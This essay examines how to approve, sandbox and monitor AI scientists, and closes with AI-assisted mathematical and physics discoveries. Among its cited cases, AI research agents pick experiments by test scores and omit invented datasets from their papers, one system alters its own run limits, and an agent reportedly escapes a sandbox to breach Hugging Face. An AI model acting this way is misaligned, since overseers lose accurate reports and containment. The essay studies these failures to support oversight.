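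The reviewers' odds may be better. An approver would need to know how often the AI scientist had been right when it was 90% sure, and the early evidence is mixed. In Kanke's experiments, agents' forecasts beat a simple base rate but were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the plans.

Review afterwards does not encourage every wild claim either. When an experiment is noisy and researchers in the field are nearly certain of the answer, they dismiss a surprising result as a fluke, so a researcher who wants to publish avoids such questions. The model compares questions of equal importance, though, and an unlikely treatment for a deadly disease may be worth testing even if everyone expects it to fail.

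Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*, reports Bergstrom's example of this caution. The European Research Council boasted in a document about a programme for high-risk research that 80% of the programme's projects had produced major advances. The projects can't have been very risky if so few failed.

The model suggests that approvers should judge the safety and merit of an AI scientist's proposal at different times. They have to judge safety before the experiment, since a later verdict cannot undo an accident, but they can often wait for the result before judging merit.

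Rewarding results can also discourage risky projects. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, a 2024 paper by the same two researchers, argues that scientists reward one another for results because nobody can verify how much effort or risk went into a project, and that they therefore choose projects that are sure to produce results. An AI scientist's logs record much of its effort, so its operators could give it credit for a well-run project that fails. To get the protection that MONA's overseer provides, they would still have to keep the results out of its training reward.

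### Ratings before and after the work

Reviewers often misjudge from a written proposal whether the work will succeed. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested 43 ideas for research on language models that experts had already rated, 19 written by people and 24 by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They randomly assigned each idea to one of 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and then wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

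| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas initially scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores then fell significantly more on each. Their final scores were lower than those of the human ideas, but the difference is not statistically significant when the analysis uses one average score per idea.

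The researchers had changed only details of the experiments, such as datasets and sample sizes, so the ideas were the same. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed a method would work, but once they saw results, they noticed small gains, missing comparisons and high computing costs. For six AI ideas, a planned evaluation by human experts was dropped because it was too expensive, but excluding those ideas did not change the conclusions.

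These reviewers overrated the AI ideas instead of rejecting them as unfamiliar. For approval decisions, it matters more that scores before and after execution were mostly only weakly correlated, and that the correlation on excitement was moderately negative for AI ideas. An approver who rejects a proposal because it seems unlikely to work, or accepts one because it sounds exciting, is therefore relying on a poor forecast. The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, and the agent that produced the AI ideas is now old, so the drop in scores after execution may be different for current systems.

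Since then, testing has become much easier in fields where an experiment is a program. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), GPT-5 executed between 42% and 78% of the ideas it received, depending on the task and on the model that proposed them. By October 2026, the agents in Kanke's study had delivered results for 412 of the 415 experiments, which were designed to be small, with at most 45 minutes on a single graphics processor for each attempt. Reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues averaged more than 52 minutes per review, so running a small experiment can now take less time than having an expert judge one.

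### More proposals than anyone can read

The scientists in the survey took about 15 minutes to rate five ideas, or about three minutes each. At that speed, one person would need almost 11,000 hours, or more than five working years, to rate the 219,655 ideas that Tang and Yang generated.

A large number of proposals can also make approvers more conservative. *Distant search, narrow attention* (Piezunka and Dahlander, 2015) examined how 922 organisations responded to 105,127 suggestions they had invited from outsiders. The organisations were less likely to pay attention to a suggestion the further it was from what they knew, and this tendency grew stronger as they received more suggestions. If approvers at a laboratory behave similarly, an AI scientist that makes more proposals may reduce the chance that anyone considers its most unfamiliar ones.

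Having more proposals to review also makes it more likely that a dangerous one is approved. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous and an approver catches 90% of the dangerous ones. With 100 proposals, there is about a 1% chance that a dangerous one gets through. With 10,000, the laboratory should expect one to get through, even if the approver never tires.

Merging duplicate proposals before review would help approvers, because much of a model's output repeats a few ideas. Approvers can also save time by not estimating the chance of success for proposals that are cheap and harmless to test.

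### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to have the approver judge only safety. But an approver who can't tell what an experiment will do may call it unsafe simply because it is strange. The laboratory could require approvers to name a specific harm, and how it might happen, whenever they refuse a proposal. It would then allow experiments whose dangers nobody can yet describe, and Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent was designed to avoid exactly those dangers. Guardrails that predict harm have a similar problem, since they have the least data about unfamiliar experiments.

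A review that checks only for safety will also approve more proposals than most laboratories can run. One way to choose among them is to set a quota for ideas that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments a month and reserves ten for such ideas. If ordinary experiments succeed 40% of the time and unlikely ones 2%, the laboratory gives up an average of four ordinary successes a month for 0.2 unlikely ones. The quota is worthwhile only if an unlikely success is at least 20 times as valuable as an ordinary one.

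A quota also helps only if people fill it. From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation let its staff award small exploratory grants without peer review. The Good Science Project, which writes about research funding, concludes from this that staff may be unwilling to use such freedom. A laboratory might therefore have to make the quota compulsory.

Some funders will support an unlikely idea if one reviewer is enthusiastic about it. Since 2017, the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer a "golden ticket" that guarantees funding for one proposal, even if the rest of the panel dislikes it. Many scientists would probably welcome golden tickets. In an experiment described in *Choose Your Moments*, biomedical researchers preferred to fund projects on which reviewers disagreed, while funding agencies typically rely on average scores.

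Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, compared two ways of selecting from 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. One rule chose papers with a single unusually enthusiastic reviewer, and the other chose those with the highest average score. When each rule could select a number equal to 10% of the accepted papers, the papers selected by average score later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations. Selecting papers with a single enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a lottery.

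This is limited evidence against using one supporter's enthusiasm to fill a quota. Wang inferred enthusiasm from scores instead of observing real golden tickets, and the papers described finished work. The study also measured average citations, whereas golden tickets are meant to find rare exceptions.

Choosing proposals by lottery removes the approver's taste from the decision. The Health Research Council of New Zealand allocates some grants by ballot among applications that have passed peer review, and applicants favour this by about two to one. A lottery makes most sense where reviewers' rankings are mostly noise. In an Australian analysis that Wang cites, 59% of funded grants would sometimes have gone unfunded with a different set of reviewers.

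But a lottery also discards what the reviewers do know. In Wang's comparison, selection by average score beat a lottery by 6.6 percentile points. With an AI scientist, if the model proposed the same idea in half of its attempts, that idea would also get half of the tickets. The laboratory would need to give each distinct idea one ticket, and only after the idea had passed the safety check.

The remaining remedy is to approve the limits of a whole campaign instead of each step, as the researcher in Toronto did. Requiring approval at every step is especially likely to stop unfamiliar work. If an approver rejects one unfamiliar step in five, and a project needs ten of them, only about 11% of projects reach the end.

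*The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* compares research funded by project grants with research funded by prizes. Grant applicants included risky elements but kept them out of the core of the proposal because they expected conservative panels. An AI scientist that learns from approvers' decisions may do the same if they demand a detailed plan for the whole campaign. Approvers can avoid this by approving only the limits on the campaign.

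Approving limits for a whole campaign, rather than each step, leaves fewer chances to stop a mistake. Steps that each stay within the limits may still do harm in combination, for instance when two permitted chemicals react with each other. The approver has to foresee such combinations before the campaign starts, when nobody knows which steps the AI scientist will choose.

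## What a sandbox can and cannot settle

An approver who can't foresee what a proposal will do can ask for a trial in a sandbox, a setting that limits the trial's effects outside. How useful the trial is depends on containment, which is how little code, heat, chemicals, organisms or information escapes, and on transfer, which is how well the results hold outside the sandbox.

A sandbox can be safe or realistic without being both. A computer model of a reactor can't burn anyone, but it may leave out a side reaction. If the test uses a small real reactor instead, the side reaction will occur, but someone could get burned.

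| Sandbox | What can escape | What its results can miss | Cost of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Little besides the proof | Whether the formal statement means what people intended | Usually very low |
| Isolated code | A program that finds a way out | Differences between test data and real use | Low to moderate |
| Simulator | Nothing physical | Whatever the model omits or gets wrong | Low to moderate |
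| Physical laboratory | Heat, toxic substances, organisms | Differences in scale and surroundings | High |

### Exact checks

A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. In Lean, a widely used checker, a small core program called the kernel checks the steps. *NOVA* (2026) treats such checking as effectively perfect relative to the formal statement, because the checker rejects every invalid proof. The result doesn't depend on how strange the idea behind a proof is or how unreliable its author is. A system can therefore try anything, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

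*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of the theory of machine learning, found three faulty statements that had survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The AI kept failing to prove them and responded with ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. Checkers can also have bugs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes one in Lean, since fixed, that let unproved goals count as successes.

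*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) extends the method beyond mathematics. An AI system writes out the assumptions its argument needs, a person approves or rejects each one, and Lean checks the reasoning that follows. But Lean can't check whether an assumption about a molecule is true, so someone still has to check it against evidence from the real world.

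### What a clean test leaves open

Exact checking works well for discoveries but less well for safety. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains the difference through the logical form of the two claims. "This theorem has a proof" is a claim that something exists, so one valid proof settles it. "No input makes this program do harm" is a claim about every input. One harmful input refutes it, but establishing it requires a proof that covers every input, no matter how many harmless tests have been run.

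They prove that a better source of candidates doesn't remove this limit. Suppose a system searches for a harmful input to a program and stops after a fixed number of attempts. Finding one proves the program is unsafe, but if the system finds none, it may have stopped too early, as it will for infinitely many unsafe programs. A cleverer search finds more of the dangers in those attempts, but finding none still doesn't guarantee that the program is safe.

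A contained trial of an AI scientist's proposal can therefore establish that the proposal works in the case tested, or that it is dangerous. A trial without incident is weaker evidence that the proposal is safe, because the danger may appear only under different conditions. Likewise, a sandbox that passes its tests may still fail under other conditions. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Kang and Kim cite OpenAI's own account that it had tested and validated the environment beforehand.

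### Why noisy tests count against strange ideas

In biology, a test may accept a bad candidate or reject a good one. *NOVA* describes such a test by the share of good candidates it accepts and the share of bad ones it accepts. The second share matters most for strange ideas, because few of them are right.

Suppose a laboratory test accepts every correct hypothesis and 5% of incorrect ones. The table compares 1,000 conventional hypotheses, of which 200 are correct, with 1,000 strange ones, of which one is correct.

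| Hypotheses | Correct ones accepted | Incorrect ones accepted | Chance that an accepted one is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, one test | 200 | 40 | 83% |
| Strange, one test | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Strange, passed three independent tests | 1 | 0.1 | 89% |

The same test gives good evidence for a conventional idea and almost none for a strange one. Repeating the test solves the problem if the errors are independent, but it takes time, and a contaminated reagent could produce the same error in every repeat. Real tests also reject some correct hypotheses. If each test accepts 80% of them, a correct hypothesis has a 51% chance of passing three in a row. If the check is exact, one pass is enough for either kind of idea.

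Mathematics and biomedicine differ in cost and speed, as Zitnik described, and some hypotheses can't be tested at all for years, or until someone builds a new instrument. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up different fields at different rates, depending on how far each can remove such bottlenecks. A laboratory that can run only a few tests has a good reason to favour conventional hypotheses, even if every experiment is safe.

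### Flaws in simulators and laboratories

Simulating a physical trial takes little time or money, but a system searching inside a simulator can exploit the simulator's mistakes. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The hiding team learned to push ramps through the walls at a particular angle so that the seekers couldn't use them. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, which worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along without touching the ground.

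Simulators that learn from data can also be unreliable in situations their data barely covers. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom and then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting fireballs, which was impossible in the real game. The researchers explained that such strategies succeed by reaching situations where the imitation had little data. An AI scientist's strange proposals could cause the same problem, since they also lead away from the simulator's data. The simulator is therefore likely to be least reliable for the ideas that most need testing in simulation.

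Real equipment has no simulated physics to exploit, but its surroundings can affect the results. Two researchers used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a steady electrical oscillation. The best circuit earned a near-perfect score, but it turned out to be a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, so it would probably have failed in a room without them.

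Laboratory measurements can mislead too. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The instrument identified molecules by mass and couldn't distinguish the two, so the system continued and produced a mixture. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement.

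The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, illustrates that a laboratory can contain accidents without ensuring that its results are reliable. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that its robots work overnight without people. If a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops and a graduate student gets a message. A 2023 paper reported that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days, but the paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new.

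### Cheating without escaping

Most reward hacking doesn't require escaping the sandbox, because the score is inside it with the agent. The AI Scientist, for example, altered its own run limits. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, for four subtler kinds of bad research practice. They invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. A program had to learn a hidden rule that accepted or rejected sequences of coloured shapes.

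**Choosing easy benchmarks.** Each system had to choose four of 20 datasets as benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing methods. The datasets ranged from easy to extremely hard. They had random names and appeared in random order, and the only clue to their difficulty was the best earlier score on each. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, and did much the same when the researchers removed the scores. The AI Scientist-v2 did use the scores, which raised the share of its choices in the easiest fifth of the datasets from 18.0% to 47.1%.

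To check whether the systems trained on test data, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the true rule would then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test data. They found no evidence of this in 20 runs of each system. But The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% accuracy in three runs and 97.5% in another, because it had used a smaller sample or made up its own dataset. Agent Laboratory did something similar twice. Its papers didn't mention the change, and neither did some of The AI Scientist-v2's.

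Luo and colleagues tested whether AI scientist systems would report whichever measure made their methods look better. They gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. They planted errors in the test labels so that results looked better on one measure than on the other. A system that chose the more favourable measure would have switched between them. Agent Laboratory instead reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs that listed it first, and usually reported both when the colour measure came first. The AI Scientist-v2 often reported both, but sometimes replaced them with measures of its own. The researchers concluded that the choices were arbitrary, not deliberately misleading.

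**Selecting after the fact.** Researchers normally choose a method using training and validation data and use the test data only once, at the end, because choosing by test score lets luck inflate the result. If 20 methods are all 70% accurate and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 72.7% on a test with 1,000 examples. To see what the systems relied on, Luo and colleagues ranked five experiments from each of 20 projects by their results. They then reversed only the order of the test scores, so that the best experiment in training and validation had the worst test score.

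| Experiment the system selected | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist-v2, original scores | The AI Scientist-v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Both systems were clearly using test results to make selections, and their designers had given the selection step access to those results. This is the most serious of the four findings because such selection makes every reported result look better than it is. Hiding the test data until the end would prevent this, but restricting network access or otherwise isolating the system would not.

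Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether projects contained each of the four faults, using sets in which half the projects did. When the model read only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. When it could also read the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

Outsiders often can't make this check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. The pitfalls study covered only two systems, both now old, so its percentages may not apply to current ones. But a newer model could also select on test results if its designers left those results visible.

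### Predicting an action or trying it first

A sandbox can also serve as part of the gate. Before each action, a system either predicts what the action would do or tries it in a separate copy of the environment. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with agents doing digital office work, and also tested prediction with simulated household tasks.

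They compared agents without predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction but were free to ignore it, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate. At the gate, a language model predicted each action's consequences, and the agent had to revise the action if it looked too risky. The table compares agents without predictions to those with the gate. The office scores run from 0 to 100, and the household figure is the share of tasks that an agent completed with confirmed safety.

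| Agent | Office safety | Office completion | Safe household success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made office work safer for all four agents, though two of them completed noticeably less of it. In the household, the gate helped only Gemini. With the gate, the models processed about six times as much text in the office and three times as much in the household. Optional predictions were less useful and lowered the office safety scores of Qwen and GLM. Agents sometimes took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of what they already planned to do.

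The forecasts were a weak point. Many predictors were right about most actions but missed many of the risky ones. This can easily happen when risk is rare. If five actions in 100 are dangerous, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but misses all five. Several predictors were also much worse at detecting risk beyond the next action.

Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts to test whether the agents used their content. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text but kept the risk verdicts, Qwen's office safety score rose by another 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. Reversing the verdicts gave Qwen a safety score of 90.1 but a completion score of only 13.7. An agent that does almost nothing has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score means little without a measure of useful work.

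The researchers then replaced the forecast with a real trial. They ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the office environment and checked the result against the safety rules before deciding whether to allow it. This raised Gemini's safety from 72.2 with the ordinary gate to 82.4 and slightly improved its completion. For Qwen and GLM, safety was slightly lower than with forecasts, at 84.7 and 73.8, and Qwen's completion fell to 78.3.

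Violations continued because each trial covered only one action, while harm can depend on what the agent does later. A gate can block a dangerous action and then allow it while the danger remains, as happened in a household case that used forecasts. An agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked this and recommended switching the strip off, but the strip had no working switch in the simulation. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured with the strip still on and failed the safety check.

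An AI scientist's gate would need to test longer plans, including what the agent might do after an unexpected result. That is harder than copying the current state and running one command, and in much laboratory work the state can't be copied.

### Keeping a reactor within its limits

For physical experiments, *Safe-SDL* proposes controls that don't depend on the AI's judgement. An operating domain sets the limits within which the laboratory may run, such as maximum temperatures, forbidden mixtures and areas a robot must not enter. Each limit has the form c(x) ≤ 0, where x is the laboratory's state. For a reactor that must stay at or below 100°C, c(x) = T − 100, where T is the reactor's temperature in °C.

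This isn't enough by itself. A reactor at 99°C that is heating by 5°C a minute is still within its limits, but it won't be for long. A control barrier function also takes the rate of change into account. Let h = 100 − T, the remaining margin. The controller requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh, which means dT/dt ≤ γ(100 − T),

where γ sets how fast the margin may shrink. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the permitted heating rate is a tenth of the remaining margin per minute. Suppose the AI always asks for 3°C a minute.

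| Temperature | Fastest permitted heating | What the reactor does |
|---|---|---|
| 60°C | 4°C a minute | Heats at 3°C a minute, as requested |
| 90°C | 1°C a minute | Heats at 1°C a minute |
| 99°C | 0.1°C a minute | Heats at 0.1°C a minute |
| 100°C | 0 | Stops heating |

The controller chooses the permitted command closest to the AI's request, so it leaves the request unchanged when the temperature is well below the 100°C limit. If the measurements and the model of the reactor are accurate, the temperature can approach that limit but never exceed it.

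The guarantee also requires enough control over the temperature. Suppose that at 90°C the reaction adds 3°C a minute. To keep the total rise to 1°C a minute, the controller must cool the reactor by at least 2°C a minute. If the cooling system can lower the temperature by only 1.5°C a minute, no command satisfies the rule, and the temperature may rise out of control.

*Safe-SDL* therefore adds a simulation before any physical step. The system records the AI's request, reserves the equipment, simulates the whole operation and checks the result against the limits. It sends commands to the hardware only after this check, and it stops if the measurements differ too much from the prediction. In one case, an AI planner wanted to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicted a temperature spike of 300°C, so the system rejected the plan. The AI then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop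 over 30 minutes, which passed. One success doesn't show how often such simulations would fail to predict a runaway reaction.

For a new reaction, nobody may know how much heat to expect. *Safe-SDL* recommends assuming a high value and keeping to narrow limits until measurements justify wider ones. Caution then depends on what is unknown about the physical process, not on how unusual the hypothesis is. A strange hypothesis can go ahead if testing it needs only a well-understood reaction, but an unfamiliar reaction has to start small even when the hypothesis is conventional. This fits the aim of proposing freely and acting cautiously much better than a general penalty on novelty would.

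The controls protect only against dangers that someone has written down. Dharna and colleagues describe an AI controller that kept the superheated gas in an experimental fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. Nobody had thought to forbid this because no engineer would have used the coils that way. The method worked, but it put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the team not to use it again, and the team took the coils out of the AI's control.

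### What leaves the sandbox

Knowledge is harder to contain than heat or organisms. A sealed laboratory may contain a dangerous virus while its computers produce a description of how to make the virus spread more easily. Reviewing experiments in advance can't always prevent this, because the people who approve an experiment may not know what it will reveal. Some results therefore need a check before release, just as some proposals do.

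Lists of known dangers can help with such a check. *Safe-SDL* cites ChemCrow, an AI system for chemistry that compares requests with lists of controlled substances before it plans a synthesis. But a list can't include a poison that nobody has discovered, so the least familiar results are again the hardest to screen.

Something that proved harmless in a sandbox still has to be tried outside it for the first time. Suppose a reaction is safe in a small flask, and a company builds a vessel of the same shape that is ten times as wide and ten times as tall. The vessel holds 1,000 times as much material, which can release 1,000 times as much heat, but it has only 100 times the surface area, so each litre has a tenth of the cooling surface it had in the flask. Engineers know about this effect and can allow for it, but with a new kind of material or organism, we may not yet know which differences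 between the sandbox and the outside world matter.

Sandbox trials, however many, cannot rule out a theory that differs from its rivals only in what it predicts outside the sandbox, just as no past data can rule out the doomsday copy in Cohen and Hutter's proof. Settling the matter requires other evidence, such as an understanding of why the result should carry over, or a small, easily reversed first use outside.

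*Safe-SDL* suggests giving a system more autonomy only after a record of safe operation, typically hundreds of operations without an incident. Such a record is useful but limited evidence of safety. If each operation carried a 1% risk of an incident, there would still be about a 5% chance of completing 300 without one. This calculation also assumes that the next operation resembles the previous 300, which may not be true after a discovery.

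## Discoveries that broke with precedent, in idea or in act

If most discoveries need only a new idea and a familiar test, an AI scientist that can propose anything but is restricted in what it carries out will miss few of them. Past discoveries can be used to check that assumption. In some, only the idea broke with precedent, while in others someone did something nobody had done before. For each one, it matters who could check the result, how much harm an error could have done, and whether the discovery could still have happened if only actions had been restricted. AlphaGo's Move 37 was both a new idea and a new act, but an error could only have lost a game of Go.

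### A conjecture that most experts believed

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid does slightly better, with at least

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs for some constant C. The exponent creeps down towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

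OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its general-purpose models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The factor n^0.014 grows slowly, reaching only about 25 when n is 10^100, but it grows without limit.

Most experts had expected Erdős's unit distance conjecture to be true. In Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine mathematicians simplify the proof and comment on it. Thomas Bloom thinks most people who worked on the problem were probably trying to prove Erdős right. Timothy Gowers, who had thought about the problem a little, admits that it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

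The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The natural next step for anyone trying to improve on the grid is to replace these with a richer number system, known as a number field, and take ever larger sets of points from it. Sawin explains that this gives exactly Erdős's bound for every field, a discouraging result because it gives no sign that a better field would help. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and moved through a sequence of increasingly complicated fields. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once looked briefly for a counterexample and thought of doing this, but found it a frightening approach that often fails.

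The ideas behind the counterexample were already in the literature. An OpenAI researcher told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine mathematicians could have found the counterexample with a similar amount of work, but that nobody had a reason to bring them together to look for one.

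Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. "Look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint to someone who finds proof and disproof equally promising, and it contains more information for someone who is sure the conjecture is true. A KL penalty would measure the same step in much the same way. For example, if a base policy attempts a disproof once in 100 times, a policy that always attempts one diverges from it by 4.6 nats. Training a model to stay close to what mathematicians usually do would therefore have discouraged the choice that mattered most here, though a limit of five nats would have allowed it.

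People checked the proof. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Victor Wang points out that a complete argument fits into a few pages, and that mathematicians might have been less willing to check a much longer one. An error would have wasted some of the checkers' time. The whole discovery was text, so a gate on actions would have had nothing to stop.

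It also led people to new results. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture. Bloom had thought about that problem before and credits part of the success to knowing that such a thing might be possible.

### A counterexample short enough for a social media post

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in its general form in 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, every point has a small neighbourhood in which the map sends no two points to the same place. Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose determinant is a non-zero constant can always be reversed by another polynomial map.

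In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a map in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check these values by hand. For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

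Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains why blind search would almost certainly have missed the counterexample. Its three polynomials have degree up to seven, so their Jacobian determinant could have had degree 18, and more than 1,300 of the determinant's coefficients have to vanish. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients in total to adjust.

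Experts were less united on the Jacobian conjecture than on Erdős's. Borisov (2020), in *Projective geometry approach to Jacobian Conjecture*, thought it quite possible that the conjecture was false, especially in higher dimensions. It also had a long history of wrong proofs. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* names the famous mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner among those whose arguments contained subtle errors. Given this history, mathematicians would have been very suspicious of a long proof from an AI system.

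People can check a short counterexample without trusting its source. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls that someone had already checked the counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified it in a different proof checker, Isabelle, and extended it to every dimension above three (2026, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*). The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

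Mathematicians verified the counterexample before they understood it. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one could check the answer but would like a story behind it. Tao published a more geometric explanation within two days, though one step still looked like a miracle to him. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) later gave a general construction in which the map can merge arbitrarily many points.

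Before someone calculated the determinant, an overseer who rewards only ideas whose merit they can see, as under MONA, would have had little reason to prefer this formula to any other. But they could have approved the calculation without understanding the formula, because multiplying out any polynomials is harmless.

The idea may not have been far out of human reach. Arno van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985, and the counterexample surprised him. van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, rebuilds it from simple algebra. He starts from the polynomial

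x + x²y + x³z = x(1 + xy + x²z).

A polynomial that splits into factors like this can never be part of a reversible map. So if two more polynomials made the determinant a non-zero constant, the three together would be a counterexample. He looks for them by making the simplest choice at each step, and arrives at Alpöge's map in different coordinates. However, he already knew that a counterexample existed, and a former student had pointed out that one part of Alpöge's map splits into factors. The derivation is good evidence that people could have found the map, but much weaker evidence that anyone would have looked in the right place.

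### Lopsided experiments

AI systems have also proposed unfamiliar experiments that people then built from familiar parts. In 2014 Mario Krenn was a doctoral student in Vienna, looking for a way to produce a certain state of three entangled photons. The state is

(|0,0,0⟩ + |1,1,1⟩ + |2,2,2⟩)/√3,

which means that a suitable measurement of any one photon gives 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability and the other two always match it. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* describes how Krenn and his fellow students spent months at a blackboard without finding a design.

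Krenn then wrote a program, Melvin, to search for one. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes how the program works. Melvin places beam splitters, mirrors, holograms and other common components at random along the photons' paths, calculates the resulting state exactly, and keeps the designs that meet the user's criteria. There were about 10^15 possible arrangements. In roughly 150 hours on a notebook computer, Melvin found 51 experiments that produced different kinds of entanglement, including the one Krenn wanted.

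The designs looked odd to physicists. In 50 of the 51, one of the four photon paths never mixed with the others, which made the set-up asymmetric even though the state that Krenn wanted is symmetric. Krenn's supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, thought that some bias had kept the team from finding the design themselves. Melvin had no such bias because it chose components at random. Robert Fickler, who worked on the experiment, is less impressed. He conceded to Quanta Magazine that the team hadn't come up with the design, but said that they could have.

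It took about four years to make the experiment work. *Experimental GHZ Entanglement beyond Qubits* (2017) reports the first creation of the state in a laboratory. *Twisted Photons* (2017) gives the measured overlap with the ideal state as 75.2%, with an uncertainty of 2.9 points. If any of the photons had been entangled in only two dimensions, the overlap could not have exceeded 66.7%.

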